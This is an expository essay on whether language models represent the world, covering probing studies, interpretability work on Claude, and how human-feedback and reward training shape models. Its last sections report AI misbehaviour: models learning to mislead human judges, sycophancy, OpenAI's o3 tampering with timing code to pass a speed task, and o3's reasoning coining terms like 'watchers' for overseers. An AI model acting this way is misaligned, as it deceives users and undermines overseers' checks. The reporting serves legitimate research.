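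People often mention neighbouring towns together, so a model may well learn some of its geography from which names occur near each other. That would explain how the model acquired a rough map, but it wouldn't show that the map doesn't exist. A more serious limitation is that reading coordinates from a model's activations does not show that the model uses them to answer which of two cities is further north.

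Other studies come closer to the story about the key. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) gave two language models further training on texts about changing situations. Kenneth Li and colleagues report that the models' activations then encoded the state of the situation at least weakly. Millière and Buckner describe later work by Feng and Steinhardt on how models connect things with their properties. On certain tasks, a model gives each thing and its property matching abstract tags. If a model handled the story this way, the key and the red box would share one tag, and the letter and the blue box another. Such tags can connect any object with any box, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

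### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, asked whether language models represent the differences between likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, someone can cool a drink with ice, or less commonly with snow, but not with fire, and "Someone cooled a drink with yesterday" makes no sense. Training text is an unreliable guide to these differences because it includes many fantasy novels and because people write about unusual events more often than their rarity would suggest.

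The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in the category of event. For each pair, they subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at the other's. They averaged these differences to get a direction, for example from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. The method worked much better in models with at least 2 billion weights than in smaller ones. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the method separated even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

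An alternative explanation is that the directions only measure how likely a sentence is as text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that sentence probabilities could also separate the four categories. However, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues showed in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that models can give an impossible sentence a higher probability than a merely unlikely one when the impossible sentence contains closely related words, as in "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability.

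Lepori and colleagues used similarly misleading sentences. In one pair, either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. The microscope is more closely associated with the topic, which systematically distorted sentence probabilities but usually not the internal directions. The directions also distinguished "The laptop bought the teacher" from "The teacher bought the laptop", which contains the same words. These are the study's most important results for claim 3, because word association favours the wrong answer in the first case and doesn't help in the second, yet the activations contain the information needed to get both right.

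It is less clear what the directions represent. The direction separating improbable from impossible events was related to several human ratings, including how likely an event was, how easily people could picture it, and whether the sentence was grammatical. The direction separating impossible from nonsensical events was related mainly to how easily people could picture the scene. The nonsensical sentences used to find that direction all put an abstract noun such as "yesterday" where a concrete one belonged, so it may partly detect abstract nouns. None of the other collections of sentences contained both impossible and nonsensical events, so this distinction was never tested on new material.

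Predictions based on the directions in one Gemma 2 model match human disagreement well. Everyone surveyed said that someone could stay awake for five hours, 53 per cent said so for five days, and 5 per cent for five years. The model-based predictions were 94, 67 and 25 per cent. Predictions based on the model's sentence probabilities were 59, 63 and 60 per cent, which hardly distinguishes the cases.

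In the Brown University release, Lepori explains that when people were evenly divided over whether a sentence described something impossible or improbable, the models also assigned roughly 50 per cent. But the percentages came from a small statistical model that the researchers had fitted to people's answers about other sentences. It converted each sentence's position along the directions in the language model into a percentage. The language model's contribution was still substantial, because the same conversion worked much less well with sentence probabilities.

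The evidence that models use these directions is preliminary, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. They added the directions to a model's activations while it was completing sentences. A Gemma model originally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon", but produced "new song" when they pushed it towards the impossible and "smile" when they pushed it towards the nonsensical. But pushing a Llama model towards the nonsensical after "Someone hit the ball with a" gave "hammer", "bat" and "club", which are all possible. On average the completions became less likely in the expected order, though a sufficiently disruptive change to the activations might also make a model's output strange.

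### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict very well without a coherent representation of what it is predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models nearly always proposed turns that a driver could make, and by that measure they seemed to have learned the streets.

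The researchers then checked whether the models were consistent. If two routes bring a taxi to the same junction on the way to the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different junctions, at least some continuations should differ. The models often violated these conditions. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The models also performed badly when they had to handle detours. A driver with an accurate map can find another way when a road is closed, but these models had mostly learned to give directions for trips without disruptions.

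Models that learned from random routes did better than those that learned only from the shortest ones, probably because random driving covers more of the streets. Othello-GPT made fewer illegal moves after training on random games than on championship games, though it also saw far more random games. All these models were trained to predict the next token, so the failure is not an inevitable result of that objective. What the network learns depends heavily on whether the training data include cases where the shortcuts fail.

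In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems. If it had done this by learning Newton's law of gravitation, it should have been easy to adapt to predicting the forces on the planets. But after further training on forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

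This is strong evidence against the claim, which Pietsch attributes to Sutskever, that good prediction leads a model to the hidden laws behind its data. It is much weaker evidence that the model represented nothing about the planets. Kepler described their orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with the law of gravitation. A model could likewise represent a planet's position and the shape of its orbit without representing the force that keeps it in orbit.

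The taxi study is more damaging, because a model of the city should contain an accurate street map. Still, a model with an inaccurate map is different from one with no map at all. Millière and Buckner distinguish a minimal world model, which only has to preserve some of a domain's structure in a way the system relies on, from one that is consistent throughout. Othello-GPT meets the minimal standard, and the taxi models show that a network can predict almost perfectly while falling far short of the stronger one.

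### From surface patterns to the question of reference

A model trained on prediction can represent the situations that its text describes. Claim 3, that such a model represents only surface patterns among words, is therefore false as a general claim. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict tokens, yet researchers can read the state of the board from its activations. When they change one disc in that representation, the model predicts moves that fit the new board.

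For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence against claim 3 is good but less complete. Their activations hold information about places, which things belong together and which events could happen, and some of it goes beyond what word association or even the models' own output probabilities would provide. There is less evidence that the models use this information. The moves in an Othello game determine the board completely, but a story leaves out most of what is true in it, so a shortcut will often predict the next word as well as a representation of the situation would. A large model probably contains both partial records of situations and many shortcuts. Researchers would have to check each answer about the key to find out which of them produced it.

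None of this shows that a model's words or internal states refer to anything. Millière and Buckner require a system to rely on the match between structures because such matches are easy to find. But reliance does not single out one object either. The board in Othello-GPT's activations matches a wooden board with plastic discs, the mirror image of that board, and a panel of lamps that switch between two colours by the same rules. The network would predict the same tokens whichever of these the moves came from.

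On an externalist view, reference depends on causal history, so whether a model's representation of the board is about real discs depends on where its training moves came from. The championship games record moves that people made with discs on a board. A program generated the 20 million random games without any discs, yet the version trained on them represents the board more accurately. On this view, there is a stronger case that the less accurate representation is about real discs.

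The story about Mara and Tom raises the same problem. It is made up, so there is no key to refer to. If a real Tom typed the same words into a chatbot because he wanted his key back, the model's activations could be exactly the same, but there would be a key for them to be about.

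## Internal concepts and plans that reach beyond the next word

To represent where Tom's key is, a language model first has to distinguish the key that opens a box from the key of a piece of music. It starts with the same vector for both, and attention then adjusts that vector based on the earlier words.

### How context changes the vector for "bank"

In each layer, the network multiplies every token's vector by three tables of learned numbers to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. ("Key" is a technical term here, unrelated to Tom's key.) To update "bank", the network compares the query for "bank" with the key of each token so far, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. It turns these sums into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average the values.

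Suppose vectors have only two entries, one for water and one for money, and the fixed vector for "bank" is (1, 1). In "the river bank", suppose the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank". The standard conversion raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three words have values of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the weighted average is about (1.58, 0.24). The network adds this to the original vector for "bank" and gets (2.58, 1.24), which leans towards water. If "savings" replaces "river", with the same score but a value of (0, 2), the result is (1.24, 2.58), which leans towards money.

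Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which have such a simple interpretation. GPT-3 has 96 sets of tables, called attention heads, in each of its 96 layers. If a head picks out rivers, it does so because that lowered the cost function during training, not because anyone programmed it to.

Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that this procedure amounts to a theory of how context and word meaning interact. Philosophers disagree about sentences such as "The leaves are green", which seems true on some occasions and false on others when said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. Radical contextualists conclude that a word's standing meaning is never enough to be part of what someone says with it. Semantic minimalists hold that standing meanings are enough, and that they combine into a literal meaning for each sentence,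 even if speakers often communicate something else.

Grindrod finds elements of both views in the transformer. Each word has a fixed vector, which works like a standing meaning and has the same format as the vectors that attention produces. But attention almost always changes this vector, so the standing meaning rarely reaches the final interpretation unchanged.

Linguists usually distinguish "bank", whose two meanings are unrelated, from "book", which can mean a physical object or the story in it. According to the theory, a transformer handles both kinds of word in the same way, by adjusting a single vector for each word. In BERT, an early transformer, the nearest neighbours of the fixed vector for "rock" include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" and "punk".

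Grindrod openly assumes that language models interpret sentences and that the adjusted vectors contain the interpretation. His argument therefore can't be used against someone who holds claim 2, that a model's sentences mean nothing apart from what readers bring to them. He suggests that such a person could still treat a transformer as a scientific model of how interpretation might work. It is also unclear where the meaning of a whole sentence would be found under his theory, because the vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence before it is about London.

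### Tracing a calculation inside Claude

Finding a suitable vector for "bank" does not show how the network uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

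For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then discarded the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or added the same features in Claude itself.

Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The diagram showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". The step through Texas was therefore part of the calculation, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned Texas.

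Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also copies the attention weights from the original model without explaining them, so it can miss steps that work by changing which tokens the model attends to. The published cases are successes, which the researchers present to prove that such mechanisms exist, not to show how often they occur.

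### The same features in several languages

The researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

Interventions provided better evidence that Claude uses a shared calculation across languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, though they had to make the new features six times as active as they had been in the English prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer but not its content.

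To test how widely Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features between languages, Anthropic's researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and takes this as evidence for "a shared abstract space where meanings exist". However, the shared features are connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so the space is not neutral between languages.

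Models can also differ in where they start sharing representations across languages. Grindrod cites a study of fixed word vectors in which one family of multilingual models often placed translations next to each other, while another separated words by writing system.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to choose each word as it came and look for a rhyme only at the end.

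These features influenced the whole line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words in the middle to ones that led up to "habit". The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the next line ended with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The added feature overrode the rhyme, but the line still made sense because the rest of it fit the new ending. In the carrot poem, a similar change at any token other than the line break had no effect.

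In another poem, adding the "rabbit" feature produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare". This suggests that the feature does more than make the model print the word "rabbit", but it doesn't show that the feature represents an animal, because "rabbit" and "hare" also occur in similar texts.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always choose its rhyme in advance, or the substitute network lacks features for some words.

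TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as contrary to the view that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete machines. It is, if "autocomplete" means that the model represents nothing about words beyond the next one. But the finding is compatible with training on next-token prediction. People who write couplets choose the middle of a line to suit its end, so a good guess about the end improves predictions of the middle. The experiment can't show that prediction alone produced the ability, because Claude 3.5 Haiku also had post-training. Whether choosing an end word in advance amounts to intending it depends on the theory of intention.

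### Concepts that a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers looked for concepts that a model could mention but often does not. They call a representation verbalizable if it tends to make the model produce a particular token, either next or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would change the final activations there and at all later tokens. The effect depends on the text, so they averaged over a thousand texts:

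J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

Here h(t) is the layer's activations at token t, and h_final(t′) is the final activations at the same or a later token, from which the model calculates its probabilities. The researchers used J to find a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could mention in many contexts and excludes those that happen to lead to a word in one text. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens and combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

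Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping directions produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

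Exchanging the animals worked about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which is good evidence that the model represented the animal before it had calculated the number. If the direction for "spider" had already contained some of "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

A concept should also have more than one use. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

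Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space after a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. Numbers did appear there when it was asked how many characters a line had, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, its answer changed from F to S.

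The study's title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialized processes at once, and that this is the part people can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues found several comparable properties in the J-space. It accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, yet it had a disproportionate effect on later parts of the network. Removing its ten most active directions at each token over enough layers reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider almost to zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification.

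The researchers found no clearly separate specialized processors, however, and information passes through the model's layers in one direction, without the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

Anthropic invited outside commentary, including from two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) calls the finding a landmark but considers the lack of sustained activity a key difference. Dehaene and colleagues had also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into the workspace. Anthropic then added an experiment that mixed the vectors of two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while the later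 ones settled on one country. Dehaene and colleagues say that ignition has still to be fully demonstrated. The finding favours their own theory, so they are not disinterested.

The same collection contains a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, on an openly available model. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

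Two other limitations of the lens matter more for questions about meaning. It starts from single tokens, so it can find a concept only through a word. It also gives an unordered list, so if "key", "letter", "red" and "blue" were all active after the story about Mara and Tom, the lens would not show which thing was in which box.

### Meanings or abstract statistics of text

Anthropic writes of a space where meanings exist, which implies that a model holds meanings apart from particular words. A sceptic can accept every experiment described here and still say that the features are more abstract statistics of text.

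If the features are concepts, the same internal state should play the same role in every language and task that involves the concept, even in situations that rarely occur in the training text. Millière and Buckner describe a version of the sceptic's view on which language models succeed by interpolating, or handling cases similar to their training examples, and fail to generalize reliably beyond them. This view predicts that words will share features when they occur in similar contexts, but that the sharing will break down where the training text has few relevant examples.

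Features that work across languages fit both predictions. "Small" and "petit" have similar meanings, so people use them in similar contexts. The lists of words in Gurnee and colleagues' study are just as ambiguous. After the model had read the names of eight animals, many other animals were active in the J-space. The model may have been representing the category, but animal names are also the most likely words to come next in such a list.

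The experiments do count against cruder statistical accounts. If the direction for "French" were only a tendency to produce French words, exchanging it for "Spanish" should have disturbed the model's continuation of the passage. (The researchers left the activations for the passage itself unchanged, so the model could still have drawn on those to continue in Spanish. But the same information was available when it named the wrong language.)

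A feature for addition is even harder to explain by which words occur together. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active when Claude added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in a list of references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although nothing in the reference mentions addition. Adding a volume's number to 1959 gives its year, which is 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

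Another example from the same model supports the sceptic. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. This explanation matched what people write about addition rather than the model's own calculation. A model can therefore have a feature that works like a concept without using it to produce its sentences on the subject.

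None of these experiments cleanly separates the two views, because nearly all their material, such as facts about Dallas, spiders and the capital of France, is common in training text. A better test would describe an invented animal in the prompt, including its diet and an unusual number of legs, and then swap its representation with a spider's in questions about both. If the swap worked as well as it does for real animals, interpolation between remembered facts would be a poor explanation.

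Even after that result, a sceptic could still call the model's procedure statistical, though only in a sense so broad that it excludes almost nothing. The result would also leave open whether the model's words refer to things in the world, because exchanging activations only shows how one internal state affects another.

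## What training on human judgements and rewards changes

Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" shows how an internal state affects a model's answer, but not what the state is about. According to one influential theory of representation, what a state is about depends partly on why the model has it. A chatbot has its internal states partly because of post-training, where the cost function no longer measures how well the model predicts existing text.

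### Scoring whole answers

To train on human judgements, developers have a model write two or more answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They then fit a second network, the reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a single score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

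If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chose A is 0.73, so the cost is about 0.45 bits if they chose A and 1.89 bits if they chose B. Once the reward model fits the choices well, developers adjust the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. If both answers are false, the comparison still favours the one people prefer and does not record that both are false.

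The other kind of reward comes from an automatic check. A program runs the model's code against a set of tests, compares its final number with the known answer, or verifies each step of a formal proof. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. In a common version of this training, the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the four passing attempts more probable, because they scored above the average, and makes the other twelve less probable. If all 16 fail, they all score the same as the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

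Both kinds of reward can favour answers that next-token prediction would not. If people often write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model reduces its prediction error by assigning "Sydney" a high probability. A rater who knows the capital will prefer "Canberra". Similarly, a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whatever its wording. The formula for preferences contains no more meaning than the cost function for prediction, but the people who supplied the preferences had to understand the answers to compare them.

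### What training selects a state for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that post-training can connect a model's internal states to the world. They apply Harnad's old question about symbols to vectors and answer it with two conditions that philosophers developed for animals.

The first is that the state carries information about the thing it represents, though the connection may be long and indirect. People learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, and a model learns about Canberra from text by people who have been there or read about it.

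To represent something, a state must carry information about it and also be able to be wrong, as when the frog responds to a bee. The second condition is therefore that evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition. When raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training strengthens the internal states that help produce "Canberra". Those states helped because they carried information about Australia, so whether they succeed depends on a fact about Australia. Training can meet the condition even if the model still makes mistakes, because what matters is that something outside the text determines what counts as a mistake.

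In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argued that plain language models perform only linguistic tasks and so cannot represent the objects that language describes. He thought chatbots were better candidates, because they may perform tasks that concern the non-linguistic world and can share the concepts of the people they talk to. On both accounts, a system needs a task whose success depends on more than text.

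They disagree about base models. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes select for states that are about the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, and they accept that ordinary text rarely gives as clear a signal as a game with fixed rules.

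The appeal to history implies that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether their states are about anything. If an untrained network's random starting weights happened to match those of a finished chatbot exactly, it would give the same answers. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would not be about anything, because nothing selected them. Probes and interventions would give the same results on both networks, so they could not establish on their own what a model's states are about. Readers who expect meaning to make a difference to what a system can do will find this hard to accept.

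In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is fairly marginal and not why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their words are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system doesn't have to be impressive to represent things, since even simple animals have states that do. This is consistent with the rest of the theory. Play-Doh became a toy because its makers began to develop it as one, regardless of how much they changed the dough.

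Simple machines can also meet the theory's conditions. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their argument, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune an industrial controller's internal states until they guide it successfully. A defender of the theory can agree that the controller represents a boiler's temperature. The theory is not meant to show that a system understands what it represents, so a model that meets both conditions may still understand nothing.

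### Cameras and robot bodies

On this account, a model doesn't need images, because text can carry the information and post-training can provide the selection. Training on images isn't enough either. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but its training rewarded it only for matching pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of representing dogs.

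They also imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. It would still learn from other people's contact with the world, as a text model does.

Giving a language model a robot body makes no difference by itself either. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and separate software carries them out. If the robot drops a cup, the language model's weights stay the same, so the accident doesn't affect which internal states the model keeps. By contrast, developers of newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train perception, language and action together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some internal states in these models persist because they help the robot do its task.

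Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their tentative defence of prediction. If training a model to predict moves can select for a record of the board because keeping one is an efficient way to predict them, then training a model to match captions to pictures can select for a record of whether a picture shows a dog. The caption and the picture usually agree because someone photographed a dog. Their case against the body in SayCan is stronger, because the outcome of an action there has no effect on the model.

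### Whether raters reward truth

Raters reward answers that seem good to them, whereas the argument from post-training assumes that they reward accuracy. If every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would select for "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also points out that people can change their ratings at will.

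One could reply that the raters are another link in the chain, since their beliefs about Canberra depend on Canberra. That reply works for the first condition but less well for the second. Evolution rewarded frogs for catching food, because a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet gets no nourishment, however much the pellet looks like a fly. But a chatbot still gets the full reward when it convinces a rater of something false.

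People can approve of answers that aren't true, but training on their preferences can still make a model fabricate less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early use of this method. While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. Even so, on tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, the trained models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

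Later results were less encouraging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether models' answers were correct. Training the models on human feedback made them no better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems.

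The best-documented example is agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

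Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy in *SycEval* by disputing three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots gave way in 58 per cent of cases. They moved to a correct answer in 44 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in 15 per cent (the figures are rounded). The researchers count both as sycophancy, but a model that corrects a mistake may be responding to a good reason. The moves to wrong answers are better evidence that agreement was overriding accuracy.

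The figures are worse for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people who had talked to a sycophantic model about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted such models more and preferred them. Training a model on those preferences would select for sycophancy.

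Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimizing a reward pushes a model towards agreeing with the user if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree earn more reward on average. A small bias in the reward can therefore be enough to make the model agree more often.

The argument from post-training therefore holds in some areas and not in others. It is plausible for questions about capital cities, where a rater can check the answer and has little reason to prefer a false one. When a user asks who was to blame for a quarrel, training may select for something closer to what the user would like to hear.

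Automatic checks avoid part of the problem, because a program passes or fails a test based on what it does, not on whether anyone likes it. But they can still miss what the developer cared about. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, instead tampered with the code that measured the time. Automatic checks also mostly cover programs and mathematics, where the standard of correctness is clearest but a model can learn least about things like cities, boxes and keys.

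### New abilities or more reliable ones

If post-training only makes existing abilities more dependable, whatever a model represents about a problem must come mainly from prediction. But if it creates new abilities, the finished system may be able to do things that prediction alone can't teach.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (reinforcement learning is training on rewards). They let base models and their reward-trained versions attempt each problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

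Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get at each problem. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. With 128 attempts at a problem, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92 per cent. Now suppose training produces a model that always solves eight of the problems and never solves the other two. Training has raised the score on a single attempt from 2 to 80 per cent, but lowered the score on 128 attempts from about 92 to 80 per cent.

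The real results followed this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led the trained model by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

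A model with many attempts can get some answers right by guessing, and in one of the competitions Yue and colleagues used, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems. However, another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate those judgements were.

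Others argued that the training had been too short or the problems too familiar. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from another model's written reasoning, so this was not a comparison with a base model.

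The clearest evidence that rewards can teach a model a new ability comes from an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of functions with meaningless names, each of which changed a string of letters. They then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine the functions it already knew in longer chains than any it had practised, whereas a model trained on examples of correct solutions did not.

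These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. If a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, the training procedure has no success to reinforce, so rewards can't teach a skill the model shows no trace of. If it occasionally succeeds, rewards can strengthen the steps that worked, and the model can then solve problems it previously couldn't. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Charlie Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with controlled experiments, in which rewards extended the models' abilities when the problems were just beyond what they could already do and earlier training had left room for improvement.

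The test also becomes uninformative if the model gets too many attempts. A base model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof, but that would not show that it had the ability all along. At some point beyond 128 attempts, success is no longer useful evidence that the model "can already do it", and for a mathematician who needs one correct proof, the useful limit may be quite low. Repeating the comparison on the systems behind recent mathematical discoveries would be difficult because companies seldom release the base models.

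### Words with new uses in written reasoning

Developers often reward a model only for its final answer, regardless of what it writes on the way. Such a reward doesn't require the words before the answer to keep their ordinary meanings. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model trained this way without example solutions mixed languages and was hard to read. The company improved the next version with readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

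Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" far more often than ordinary text does, and often where they made little sense to a reader. "Watchers" seemed to stand for whoever might be checking the model's work. OpenAI researchers later examined a version of o3 from before its safety training and found that some terms had already taken on new uses. Long, apparently pointless repetitions came mainly with the safety training.

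Researchers disagree about how general this is. The written reasoning of most other models looks much more like ordinary English. That may be because rewards don't normally change a model's vocabulary much, or because developers took steps to keep the reasoning readable. Outsiders usually can't tell which.

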